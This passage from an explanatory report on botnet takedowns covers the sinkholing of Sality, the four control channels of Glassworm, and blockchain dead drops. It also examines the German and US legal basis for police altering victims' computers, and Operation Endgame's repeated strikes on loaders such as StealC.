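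Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, as an administrator of the botnet and asked Russia to act against him. One of the researchers who had helped, Brett Stone-Gross, warned in eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* that nothing prevented the gang from building a new botnet from scratch. Within six weeks, Krebs on Security (2014) reported a new version of the malware. It had no peer-to-peer code and relied on generated domain names and constantly changing relays, much as Avalanche did. Its developers may have lost faith in the peer-to-peer design or just wanted something they could build quickly.

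### Why Sality lasted 23 years

Sality appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files. It spread when people shared those files over a network or carried them on a USB drive, so the operator didn't need to send emails or break into anything to find new victims. It later became a peer-to-peer botnet whose only function was to install other malware.

For the last eight years, that was mostly EggJagger, a program that replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one of the operator's. Anyone who pastes the address without checking it pays the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way. If the operator had kept all of it, rising prices would have made it worth about $1.35 million by January 2025. That would be enough to support one person running a botnet that needed little upkeep.

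The operator could also turn the botnet to other uses at short notice. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, infected computers flooded a Kharkiv web forum where people were discussing the attack on their city. In September 2023, the botnet attacked a Russian cryptocurrency exchange. The operator finished the program for that attack only seconds before uploading it, which suggests a sudden quarrel.

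Because Sality spread by itself, its operators could not update it as easily as Emotet's operators, who could replace their malware many times a day. A new version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it. Sality computers therefore still communicated using the same flawed rules as twenty years earlier.

### Filling the lists with sinkholes

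The worst mistake in Sality's design was that infected computers didn't check who their peers were. They accepted any machine that was reachable from the internet and gave the right responses, so CrowdStrike could add its own machines to the botnet.

Every 40 minutes, each infected computer checked whether the super peers on its list were still online. Super peers gained reputation when they answered, and those that repeatedly failed to answer lost it and were eventually removed from the list. CrowdStrike used this routine by first sending messages that made the computers treat genuine super peers as invalid and remove them, then filling the empty places with sinkholes.

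The company started with the super peers, since they carried orders to the other infected machines. Most of those other machines were behind routers or firewalls, so the company couldn't contact them directly. It had to wait for each one to contact a sinkhole during its regular check, and then emptied that machine's list too. There were also two separate Sality networks, with incompatible protocol versions and different keys.

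An isolated computer could still do some harm. The operator distributed malware partly by sending lists of web addresses from which to download it, and a computer that already had a list could use it without its peers. The final lists for the two networks contained only nine addresses in total, several of which looked like links to pictures or PDF files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American authorities seized Sality domains in the United States and that authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe. It doesn't identify the legal authority for changing the lists on victims' computers.

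Defenders had used similar methods against Gameover Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017, and Sality's flaw was older than either operation. Sality still lasted until 2026, partly because taking it down was technically difficult. CrowdStrike researcher Tillmann Werner called it the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Coordination also took time. Since 2017, Europol had helped police forces find and take down parts of the network as they turned up in different countries. In the last weeks of the operation, the partners held what Europol called "weekly operational calls" (Muncaster, 2026, *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*). Sality may also have been a low priority, since its known thefts were tiny compared with Gameover's.

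### A million machines or 15,000?

When the operation began, Sality was delivering malware to just over 15,000 computers. The larger figures in the news, up to a million machines at its peak and 11 million IP addresses over the years, are historical. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, counts those addresses as 11 million infected devices. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* distinguishes between the figures.

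When CrowdStrike disabled the botnet, it was about 1.5% of its peak size. The operation doesn't show how long the same method would take against a million computers, though the Gameover Zeus takedown suggests the method can work on hundreds of thousands.

CrowdStrike called the botnet irrecoverable, according to Kapko. That seems fair for the computers whose lists CrowdStrike had emptied, because the operator could no longer reach them. But police announced no arrests, and the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Russian region of Bashkortostan, could try to build another botnet.

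The victims' computers also still need cleaning. Any malware that Sality had already installed remains active, so EggJagger may still be redirecting payments. Sality itself can probably keep spreading through shared files, because this never depended on the operator's orders. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to find the computers' owners.

### Glassworm's four channels

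Some botnets avoid a single point of failure without relying on infected computers to pass on orders. Glassworm, which had attacked software developers since at least early 2025, instead used public services shared by millions of people. Its operators hid malware in add-ons for programming tools and in packages of shared code. They also used stolen passwords to insert it into more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Infecting one developer's computer could spread the malware to everyone who used that developer's software.

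CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) lists four channels through which the infected computers could receive instructions or further malware. One was Solana, a blockchain (a public record of transactions that thousands of computers copy and nobody can edit afterward). Another was the shared directory of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

| Channel | What infected computers found there | Who or what could interrupt it |
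|---|---|---|
| Solana blockchain | Server addresses in the memo field of transactions | Whoever controls the wallets that post the memos |
| BitTorrent directory | Settings stored under keys written into the malware | Machines that intercept the lookups |
| Google Calendar | Encoded server paths in the titles of events | Google |
| Rented servers | The malware to install | The hosting companies |

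Infected computers used the first three channels mainly to find out where to connect next. If defenders had shut down only the rented servers, the operators could have rented new ones and posted their addresses on Solana or in a calendar. If Google had deleted the calendar events, the computers could have checked the other channels. On May 26, 2026, at 14:00 UTC, CrowdStrike therefore acted against all four channels at once, with help from Google and Shadowserver.

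The calendar and the servers each belonged to a company, so it is fairly clear how they could be closed. The other two are harder to explain. CrowdStrike seems to have used an eclipse attack on the BitTorrent directory, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*. In such an attack, defenders surround part of a network with their own machines, so that a computer's requests reach only those machines. The attack resembles what CrowdStrike later did to Sality, but the company declined to give details.

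It also spoke of a "takeover" of several Solana wallets, but did not say publicly whether it had obtained their secret keys. Nobody can delete an old memo from the blockchain, but if malware follows the latest memo from a certain wallet, whoever has that wallet's key can post a new one with a different address. Infected computers now contact a server that CrowdStrike runs, as they would if someone had posted such a memo.

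CrowdStrike named no police force as a partner and presented the operation as proof that defenders can act without "years of judicial process". In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain*, Shadowserver's chief executive said that CrowdStrike did most of the work. Google and the hosting companies could act on their own services, but it's less obvious what gives a security company the right to take over somebody's wallet. Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team responsible, acknowledged that such operations might not eliminate a gang, but said they could make its work slower and more expensive.

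### What if nobody can close the channel?

Defenders could isolate Gameover Zeus and Sality because the infected computers trusted peers they couldn't reliably verify. Glassworm's computers had better sources of instructions, but somebody could close, intercept or take over each one. A takedown of a decentralized botnet can work only if the botnet has at least one of these weaknesses, and if it uses several channels, defenders must be able to disrupt all of them.

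Criminals have lost channels of the second kind before. In domain fronting, malware appeared to connect to a respectable website, while a hidden address in the message sent it to a criminal's server at the same hosting company. According to *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026), the big cloud companies largely ended this by requiring the visible and hidden addresses to match.

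It is hard to stop computers in a peer-to-peer botnet from trusting fake peers. The malware could require a password from each new peer, but analysts can infect their own computer and extract the password. The operator could instead digitally sign every approved address, but would then have to keep issuing new lists as victims switched off or cleaned their machines.

A blockchain avoids much of this difficulty because infected computers read instructions posted by a particular wallet instead of having to trust each other. If the operator keeps the wallet's key safe, defenders can't remove or replace the instructions. Some criminals also store the malware itself on a blockchain, so infected computers don't need a server to download it from.

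This is becoming more common. *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (Chainalysis, 2026) identifies more than 15 such campaigns and attributes most of the activity to state-backed hackers, including North Koreans and Iranians. It reports a 440% increase since the release of powerful Chinese AI models that will write malicious code. The timing doesn't prove that the models caused the increase, and a few new campaigns can produce a large percentage when the total is so small. Chainalysis also sells blockchain-tracking tools, so it could benefit from reporting a growing threat. Even so, both state hackers and ordinary criminals now have a working method that domain seizures can't stop.

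Defenders would then have to work at the two ends of the channel. At the victim's end, Raghuprasad recommends watching for unusual requests to blockchains and searching computers' memory for malware. A bank whose staff have no reason to use Solana could block it. A household is unlikely to notice the traffic, and its internet provider can't block every blockchain without cutting off legitimate users.

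The malware still has to send stolen data to a server, which police can seize. But the operator can post the address of another one within minutes, so a seizure causes a short delay at best. To stop the instructions, police would have to arrest the person who holds the wallet's key or break into the computer where that person keeps it.

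## May police change software on computers that belong to victims?

Police who send a file to an infected computer alter a machine whose owner has done nothing wrong and usually hasn't agreed to it. American prosecutors get a search warrant for this. German prosecutors did it to computers infected with Emotet in 2021, under an order that combined older powers, and parliament passed a law on such measures only in November 2026. In both countries, it is still unclear what entitles police to alter computers abroad.

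### The argument over consent

In 2011, the FBI offered to uninstall the Coreflood malware for victims who agreed in writing. Asking for consent can work for a hospital with its own technicians. It is impractical for hundreds of thousands of households, because police usually have an IP address rather than a name, and most owners don't know their computers are infected. An email from a stranger offering to remove malware also looks like a scam.

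Waiting for consent also harms other people, because the gang can keep using the infected computer against them. This is probably the best reason not to give every owner a veto. Police can add that the change is small and tested, as the U.S. Department of Justice did in the Qakbot case.

Opponents worry that police could use the channel that delivers an uninstaller to send other software, such as spyware, and that the owner would not notice the difference. Police also can't test a file on every machine. If a file crashed one computer in 10,000, it would crash 70 of the 700,000 that had Qakbot, and police could not know beforehand whether any of them was in a hospital.

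Owners may also never hear that police changed their software. To warn German victims of Emotet, police sent the addresses of infected computers to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), according to slides by Linda Bertram, a prosecutor in the case (Bertram (2022), in *Gefangen im Netz*). The BSI identified the internet providers, which were supposed to tell their customers. If a provider didn't, the owner never learned that there was anything to challenge in court.

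These objections support strict limits and better notice more than they support a ban. Sven Herpig, of the Berlin think tank interface, suggests a "walled garden" order instead of secretly altering victims' computers. The internet provider then typically restricts an infected customer's connection to a few pages that explain how to clean the computer. This leaves the machine untouched and makes sure the owner notices, but it also cuts an innocent person off from most of the internet. Many people would mind that more than having police silently remove the malware.

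### The German order against Emotet

The German case began by luck when the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, learned of a server in Brazil that was distributing malware linked to Emotet and whose logs were publicly readable. The logs led to a server in Germany. The cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt prosecutors took over the case and had that server monitored. The monitoring produced no useful leads, but the BKA found many more servers to wiretap by analyzing the malware.

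The prosecutors planning the Emotet takedown had a legal problem. A seizure order normally covers particular objects, but Emotet's servers kept changing, and infected computers found them by IP address. The prosecutors also wanted to redirect the computers' traffic, which is different from physically removing a server.

The prosecutors obtained what Bertram calls a "Hybrid-Beschluss", or hybrid order, which combined elements of a seizure with the use of technical means and also covered systems that investigators discovered later. They added further seizure orders and relied on "Annexkompetenz", the idea that a legal power includes the steps needed to use it. They also sent legal assistance requests to the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania, which they drafted with colleagues there because the countries' laws allowed different things.

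According to Bertram, the police servers that received the redirected traffic existed to secure evidence. This description matters because German law separates investigating crimes from protecting people against dangers. Prosecutors direct criminal investigations under a national code, while protection is mainly the job of the sixteen states' police. The BKA has only limited powers to protect people against dangers.

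Police can easily describe recording which computers contact a server as gathering evidence, but that description fits less well when they replace the encryption keys in malware on somebody's laptop. Shutting the malware down three months later looks much more like protection. Bertram notes that the gang's original file stayed in quarantine on each computer, so the cleanup did not destroy that evidence.

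Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers, and called for a legal review even though they considered the takedown a great success. They could cite a 2008 decision in which the Federal Constitutional Court recognized a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems. The state needs a clear legal basis to interfere with that right, and an implied power seems a weak basis for altering the computers of thousands of people who are not suspects. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, but no court appears to have settled the question.

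### What the 2026 law allows

The German cabinet adopted a bill on May 27, 2026, according to the digital industry association Bitkom (2026). The bill gives new powers to the BKA and to the Federal Police, who guard borders, railways and airports. Interior Minister Dobrindt (2026) told parliament that the government was switching from reconnaissance to defense.

The Bundestag, the lower house, scheduled its vote on the bill for November 12 (Hausding, *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, 2026). The bill passed with the votes of the governing parties (*Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the states, also had to agree, and *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported its approval on November 20. The law takes effect the day after its official publication.

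The German federal government's June draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), gives the BKA three main powers. The Bundestag may have changed some details before adopting the bill, but it kept all three powers.

| What the BKA may do | Must a judge approve it? |
|---|---|
| Prohibit the operation of a computer system that is the source of a danger | No |
| Restrict, block or redirect dangerous traffic, and record what it redirects | No |
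| Read, delete or alter dangerous data on such a system | Only if the measure makes it possible to collect data from a private system without consent |

Anyone who ignores a ban on operating a system, or a provider that ignores an order to redirect traffic, can be fined up to €500,000. The BKA can use the second and third powers without the knowledge of the people affected. "Dangerous data" covers malware, its control files and logs, and data that criminals have stolen with it. Police must limit their changes to such data as far as they can, and undo them afterward if possible, unless that would defeat the purpose. They may act even if this unavoidably affects third parties.

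A system counts as private if someone uses it for personal purposes and its contents could reveal much about that person's life. The BKA may enter such a system without consent and collect data only if there is an urgent danger, such as a threat to the computers of a large number of people. In an emergency, a senior BKA official can order the entry, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

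Emotet would easily have met the test of an urgent danger. The identification requirement is harder to meet in a botnet takedown. The application and the court order must both identify the connection or device that police intend to enter, but police often learn of an infected computer only when it contacts their server. The hybrid order of 2021 covered systems that investigators had yet to discover, but the new BKA powers contain no similar clause. A judge might accept a general description of the infected computers, but the American rule on remote-access warrants covers this situation much more clearly.

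The limit on when police need a judge's approval also leaves a gap. A company's server does not count as private under this definition. A police file that only deleted malware from a home computer might not need approval either, because it would collect no data, yet it could damage the computer as badly as one that collected data.

### The critics' objections

AG KRITIS's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Cyber-Sicherheit* (2026), an entry in the German lobbying register by a group of experts on critical infrastructure, asks parliament to delete all of what it calls the "hackback" powers. Bitkom's *Maßvolle Einführung von aktiver Cyberabwehr* (2026) also opposes hackbacks but would accept clearly limited powers with a judge's approval.

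People use "hackback" to mean different things. *Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr* (Boll, Gärtner et al., 2024) defines it as digital retaliation that isn't meant to stop the attack itself, and uses "active cyber defense" for measures that are. Herpig treats the two terms as synonyms and considers attempts to redefine "hackback" a smokescreen. Removing malware from a victim's computer is clearly not a hackback under the narrower definition, but that doesn't answer Herpig's objections, which are to the government entering other people's computers, whatever its motive.

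Herpig was commenting on an earlier draft from the interior ministry. One objection concerns who may do this. Protecting people from danger is mainly a task for the states, and politicians had long discussed amending the constitution to give the BKA such powers. After the 2025 election the government lacked the necessary two-thirds majority, so, in his account, it tried to avoid the need for an amendment by spreading the powers over several federal agencies. He expects the agencies to get in one another's way because the draft had no binding procedure for coordinating them.

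Grünewald (2026), in *Grenzen setzen in der Entgrenzung*, starts from the same constitutional divisions but is more sympathetic to the BKA. When an attack begins, nobody may know whether it comes from a local criminal or a foreign army, and German law assigns those cases to different authorities. Grünewald would give the BKA provisional responsibility until the source is clear. This would help clarify who acts first, but not how far police may go inside a victim's computer.

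Herpig also objects that people can't challenge a secret measure afterward, and wants the federal data protection commissioner to review such measures independently. The June text partly addresses this by requiring the BKA to notify the owner of any system it alters. But that requirement helps little if police have only an old IP address, so an independent review still makes sense. He also asks for public statistics, like those Germany publishes on wiretaps. They would show how often police use the powers and would cost little.

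Herpig also criticizes the German government's spending plans, which add 264 posts at the BKA and 90 at the Federal Police but only 21 at the BSI. The BSI expects to use its new power to search organizations' systems for hidden attackers just three times a year at first. Herpig thinks the government should spend more on protecting its own computers, whose security federal auditors found inadequate in 2025.

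The Bundesrat asked in July whether the burdens on companies were reasonable (Bundesregierung, 2026), but it approved the law in November. Herpig doubts that the bill meets the Federal Constitutional Court's standards for entering computer systems, so that court may well make the final decision on the law.

### Whose permission covered computers abroad?

The Qakbot warrant covered only computers in the United States, but the government told the judge in its application that victims' computers "throughout the world" would download the FBI's file. By the FBI's count, about 500,000 of the 700,000 infected computers were in other countries, and the application gives no legal basis for changing them.

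American law probably didn't require a warrant for the computers abroad. The US Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico from a search by American agents. But that ruling only limits what American courts will review. It gives the FBI no rights in Brazil or India, where altering someone's computer without permission may be a crime. Boll and colleagues warn that even well-meaning security researchers can face prosecution in Germany, because active defense often requires the same techniques that criminals use.

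Treaties don't fill the gap. The Budapest Convention lets investigators access data stored in another member country without its government's permission when the data is public or someone entitled to disclose it consents. Qakbot's victims had not consented, and the rule only lets investigators access data, not change it.

The FBI could argue that it hadn't entered any foreign computer, because the infected machines contacted its server for instructions. This argument is fairly strong for ordinary victims' computers but weak for the relays in Qakbot's first tier, because the FBI planned to have its own computer contact each relay and replace part of the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice told the judge that "some" of these relays were believed to be in the United States, which implies that others were not.

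Countries that took part in the operation may have agreed to changes on their own territory, but no such agreement appears in the published court papers. It is also unclear whether every affected country agreed to the Emotet cleanup. The American warrants covered the United States, and German prosecutors asked three countries for help, but Emotet had victims in many more. Governments had little reason to protest when someone else cleaned their citizens' computers for free, though they might react differently if Chinese or Russian police did it.

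A more careful approach was technically possible. The FBI had taken one with Coreflood, when it withheld the stop command from computers abroad. But the malware kept running on victims' computers there, which is hard to defend to them when the remedy is ready.

### PlugX and the price of asking

A French security company, Sekoia, tried to solve this by asking each country. PlugX is malware that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have used for spying, and one version spreads by USB drive. That version's operators had abandoned a server address that infected computers were still trying to contact. In September 2023 Sekoia bought the address for $7 and began receiving connections from 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses a day.

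The malware had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have removed it from computers all over the world, but as a private company it had no legal authority to do so. In April 2024 it proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities would decide whether Sekoia's system should clean the computers in their territory. They could choose the simple delete command, which left infected USB drives alone, or a more thorough program that also cleaned any drive plugged into the computer. The second option reduced the risk of reinfection but meant changing the contents of people's own storage devices.

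French authorities started their cleanup in July 2024. In the United States, the FBI tested the same delete command, then used it to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers by early January 2025. It acted under nine warrants, the first obtained in August 2024, and notified owners through their internet providers.

According to Sekoia, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks and 22 showed interest in the cleanup, but only ten had a legal framework to carry it out. The campaign sent cleaning instructions to 5,539 IP addresses. Even with the American computers added, the total is under 10,000. That total mixes IP addresses with computers, but most of the infected machines evidently stayed infected.

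Respecting each country's decision therefore had a real drawback. It was tolerable for PlugX because the operators had lost control of the address and the malware was mostly a leftover. With Qakbot, computers were at risk of ransomware every day, and months of correspondence with dozens of governments would also have given the gang many chances to find out about the operation. A standing agreement, in which countries decide in advance what others may do to computers on their territory, would avoid much of the delay, but none of the cybercrime treaties contains one.

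### No-IP, 2014

The clearest harm to bystanders came from a seizure of domain names, which did not alter any victim's computer. On June 30, 2014, Microsoft took over more than twenty domain names belonging to No-IP, a Nevada company. No-IP gave customers a fixed name for a home or office connection whose IP address kept changing. Customers used these names to reach devices such as security cameras and small servers, but criminals also used them to control two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus.

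Microsoft had sued No-IP's parent company, Vitalwerks, along with the malware's alleged authors, and a federal judge in Nevada granted a restraining order without hearing Vitalwerks. Microsoft planned to block the roughly 18,000 malicious names it had identified under the seized domains and to let all other traffic through.

That failed, and Vitalwerks said about four million names used by 1.8 million customers stopped working. If that is right, fewer than one in 200 of the affected names was on Microsoft's list. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said the next day that it had restored service, but Vitalwerks said many customers still couldn't connect. Microsoft returned the domain names within days. On July 9 the companies announced a settlement in which Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals.

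The error was technical, but the secret procedure made it worse. No-IP was an established business that said it would have blocked the malicious names if Microsoft had asked. It also knew how much traffic its domains carried, which the judge and Microsoft needed to know. In the Avalanche takedown two years later, investigators checked for innocent owners before seizing names.

The harm was at least easy to reverse, because a registry can point a name back to its owner within hours. Police who send out a faulty file may have no such remedy, because a crashed computer can't contact their server to download a correction.

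## How did police change their approach after botnets came back?

Emotet stayed offline for less than ten months before computers infected with TrickBot began to download new copies of it in mid-November 2021. Qakbot's operators hardly paused after the FBI's operation in August 2023, although they had lost most of their botnet. Police in Europe and North America have since moved from single takedowns to an ongoing campaign, Operation Endgame, in which they expect some targets to return and plan to hit them again.

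### How Emotet and Qakbot returned

Emotet's operators had lost contact with their old victims, but their former customers, TrickBot's operators, gave them access to computers that TrickBot already controlled. The new copies of Emotet had new encryption keys and servers, so police could not simply send out another file. TrickBot had survived a takedown in 2020 and returned within a year in a version that was better at staying on a computer, according to ITPro's *Qakbot forced offline, but history suggests it probably won’t be forever*.

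Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen counted about 130,000 computers infected with the new Emotet by March 2022, compared with the 1.6 million that investigators had listed before the takedown. ITPro reports that Emotet was later inactive for four months and then attacked hundreds of thousands of users a day. Most of those users had presumably only received an email, so this figure isn't comparable with the counts of infected computers.

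The gang could rebuild because the takedown had mainly deprived it of servers and infected computers. Its leading members were still free and had the code, and ransomware groups still wanted to buy access to companies. In 2024 police were asking the public for information about a person known online as "Odd", whom they suspected of running Emotet.

Qakbot's operators had also kept their people and their code. In October 2023, researchers at Cisco reported that people linked to Qakbot were still emailing ransomware to victims. They suspected that the FBI had taken over the gang's command servers but not the systems it used to send email. On December 11, Microsoft saw a small campaign that sent hotel companies a new version of Qakbot in emails that seemed to come from the US tax authority. The campaign was much smaller than the earlier botnet, which had included 700,000 computers.

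Max Gannon, an analyst at the security company Cofense, had told ITPro in August that without arrests the gang would either take a very long time to return or switch to other botnets. The May 2025 indictment of Rustam Gallyamov describes a third option, working without a botnet. Police could not have prevented such attacks by sending a file to infected computers. Prosecutors allege that Gallyamov and his accomplices used "spam bombs", flooding a company with junk email and then tricking employees into giving them access to its computers. The gang allegedly did this to American victims as late as January 2025, and installed the Black Basta and Cactus ransomware.

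### Several loaders at once

The first wave of Operation Endgame took place in the last week of May 2024. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) describes it as a follow-up to the Emotet takedown. The targets included five loaders, so ransomware groups had fewer alternatives left than if police had taken down only one.

Police arrested four people in Armenia and Ukraine and took control of more than 2,000 domain names, according to DW's *Europol hits malware network in major cybercrime operation* (2024). They also published the names of eight fugitives on a "most wanted" list. Publishing the names makes foreign travel riskier for the fugitives and may deter their business partners.

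The table lists the five main waves. Most of its figures come from the campaign's own log, which includes Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. The targets for May 2025 come from Spamhaus's *Operation Endgame*.

| Wave | Main targets | Servers and domains | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains | Four arrests, eight fugitives named |
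| May 19–22, 2025 | Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, Trickbot, WarmCookie | About 300 servers, 650 domains | Arrest warrants for 20 people, €3.5 million seized |
| November 10–13, 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers | One arrest, in Greece, a week earlier |
| June 15–19, 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains | €41 million in cryptocurrency restricted |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains | No arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures |

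Police targeted TrickBot again in 2024 and 2025, after the earlier attempt in 2020, and Qakbot again in 2025, nearly two years after the FBI had uninstalled it. The organizers acknowledged the repeated targets and presented the 2025 wave as a strike against new malware and successor groups that had emerged since the first wave.

The number of servers taken down is a poor guide to a wave's importance. Gootloader lost only 14 servers in November 2026, but ransomware gangs had used it against at least 44 American victims, and it had caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018, according to Otto.

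In the June 2026 wave, police and their partners also cleaned 14,971 hacked websites that were spreading SocGholish. It infects people who visit an ordinary site, such as a restaurant's, and accept a fake browser update. Dutch police removed the hidden access points that would have let the hackers back in. But criminals have the login details of 1.4 million WordPress sites, about a hundred times the number cleaned, so SocGholish's operators have plenty of others to try. Investigators link SocGholish to Evil Corp, the Russian group behind Dridex, which American prosecutors had acted against in 2015. Maikel Rollman of the Dutch high-tech crime unit said the operation "marks the beginning of further action against SocGholish".

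Preparation still took a long time. Eurojust had been helping the participating authorities since 2022, about two years before the first wave (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). The later waves could build on existing working relationships and evidence already seized.

### Customers, money and trust

In the first wave, police seized a database of Smokeloader's customers. Its operator, known as "Superstar", sold access to infected computers, which buyers used for purposes such as recording passwords, watching people through their webcams and installing ransomware. Police later arrested some of these customers, searched homes and made warning visits to others, which they call "knock and talks". This gave customers of other loaders reason to wonder what records their own suppliers kept.

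The campaign's organizers encourage such doubts with short videos that taunt criminals and hint at how much police know about them. In November 2025 they announced that the main suspect behind Rhadamanthys, a password stealer that other criminals paid to use, had access to more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets belonging to victims. Paying customers might conclude that the seller had been keeping the most valuable stolen data.

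StealC's customers had another reason for suspicion. One of them had used a flaw in the program's control panel to steal data from the others, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft and Allies Smash Shared Infrastructure of Amadey and StealC Malware*. The operation's partners used the same flaw to collect data for the June 2026 takedown.

Criminals who trust their suppliers less would plausibly pay less or leave the market, but the police announcements give no evidence that this has happened. Buyers may instead move to a seller who seems more careful.

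Police have also gone after the money. They shut down several cryptocurrency exchanges that had handled criminal payments, and by May 2025 they had seized €21.2 million. Investigators identified and flagged the €41 million in cryptocurrency from June 2026, which restricted its use. Flagging is weaker than the FBI's seizure of Qakbot's wallets, because owners of flagged cryptocurrency may still hold the keys, even if they have trouble spending it.

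*Schlag gegen Internetkriminelle* (Knauth, 2026) reports that by November 2026, German authorities put the total seized or frozen since 2024 at more than €270 million. The €21.2 million and €41 million together make up less than a quarter of that, so the rest must come from measures that police did not announce with the main waves, or from a broader way of counting.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany used a similar approach in March 2026, when they acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets at the same time. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices. Aisuru and Kimwolf consisted largely of household electronics, such as routers, cameras and TV boxes, and criminals used them to flood websites with traffic and knock the sites offline. Operation Endgame's log does not include this action.

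It makes practical sense to disable such botnets together, because their operators look for the same kinds of poorly protected devices. If police had disabled only Aisuru, its rivals could have taken over many of the devices it lost. The devices remain vulnerable, however. Few people update the software on a TV box, and some cheap models never receive updates, so a new operator could infect them again.

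### How investigators used AI in June 2026

Amadey is a loader that criminals have used since 2018, and StealC is a password stealer that appeared in 2023. Different people developed them, but criminals often used Amadey to install StealC. In the first two weeks of May 2026, investigators linked the two to more than 140,000 infected computers.

Microsoft's investigators analyzed the malware programs Amadey and StealC with AI tools, including its assistant Copilot. They could ask questions about the malware in plain English instead of working through all its code by hand. According to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026), Copilot helped them work out what parts of the code did, decrypt hidden text and find command servers. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that this cut hours or days of work to minutes and helped investigators see that both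 programs relied on the same infrastructure.

Microsoft had sued over malware many times, usually over one program at a time. The discovery led it to use the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, an American law against organized crime, to treat both programs as parts of a single conspiracy. With this one case, it disrupted more than 200 command servers. It also cut criminals off from more than 18,000 infected computers that it had identified since the operation began.

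Microsoft sells Copilot and so has an interest in giving it credit. Microsoft also reports that the connections emerged when it and several security companies, which had been tracking Amadey, combined their findings with those of European police and other companies investigating StealC. It's therefore hard to tell how much the AI helped find the connections, as opposed to speeding up the analysis.

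Faster analysis is valuable when a gang replaces its servers every week or two, because a list of addresses soon goes out of date. But investigators still needed a US court order and cooperation from police abroad, and Microsoft doesn't claim that AI sped up either.

### Did hitting StealC twice work?

StealC is the best available test of repeated police action, because police targeted it in both waves of 2026. In June, police and their partners seized or blocked its servers and domain names, and recovered more than 25 million stolen credentials in the wider operation. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* lists some of the many participating organizations, including the Registrar of Last Resort.

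About four months later, StealC's seller was offering a more capable program called Stadia. It shares StealC's code "byte for byte", according to Varonis' *StealC Is Back, and This Time It's a RAT*. A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets a criminal control an infected computer from a distance. Stadia can steal passwords, run commands and operate a hidden desktop, according to Ahmed (2026), in *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown*.

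StealC's own network had also returned. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that German investigators traced it to Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider that the FBI had seized in October. Police took down 102 StealC servers in November.

Otto writes that the 6.4 million stolen credentials recovered in November belonged to 6.4 million victims, but Martin and Knauth both report more than 40,000 victims. One infected computer can hold the passwords for dozens of websites, and criminals may have collected the same password more than once.

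Repeated takedowns gave StealC's operators less time. Police acted again within five months, whereas Emotet's operators had about two and a half years between their return and the first wave of Operation Endgame. Customers who paid for StealC after June lost their servers again, and some may hesitate to pay a third time.

But the network had grown back to more than 100 servers in those five months. In June, Microsoft had counted just over 200 for StealC and Amadey together, so the November figure is little evidence that StealC had shrunk. No one has publicly identified the seller, and police named StealC, not the newer Stadia, as their November target, so Stadia may still be in use. Repeated takedowns have so far interrupted the business without ending it, and two rounds are too few to show whether rebuilding gets harder each time.

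### What police now count as success

Investigators have lowered their public ambitions since the Emotet takedown. The organizers of Operation Endgame said in June 2026 that they had "increased friction for cybercriminals", which should make attacks less likely to succeed and make it harder for criminals to recover after a takedown. Microsoft said its goal was "to slow the system itself" as well as to stop one operation.

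After the second action against StealC, Martin reports, Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's BKA, said, "Anyone who rebuilds their infrastructure after police action leaves new leads". On this view, a gang's return is partly an opportunity for police, because the gang has to rent servers, pay people and contact customers again while police are watching.

This approach is more realistic than expecting one takedown to finish a botnet, but it makes failure hard to recognize, because police can count a gang's disappearance as a success and its return as a source of new leads. To show that the approach works, investigators would need evidence that rebuilding costs criminals more each time or that the leads end in arrests.

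The totals that German authorities published in November 2026 don't settle this. They include 47 arrest warrants since 2024, but a warrant for someone in Russia may never lead to an arrest. They also include 17 types of malware that police have made harmless. The announcement listed StealC as one of three "further" types that police had eliminated, although Eurojust had already declared it neutralized in June.

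## What do measurements show about the effects of takedowns?

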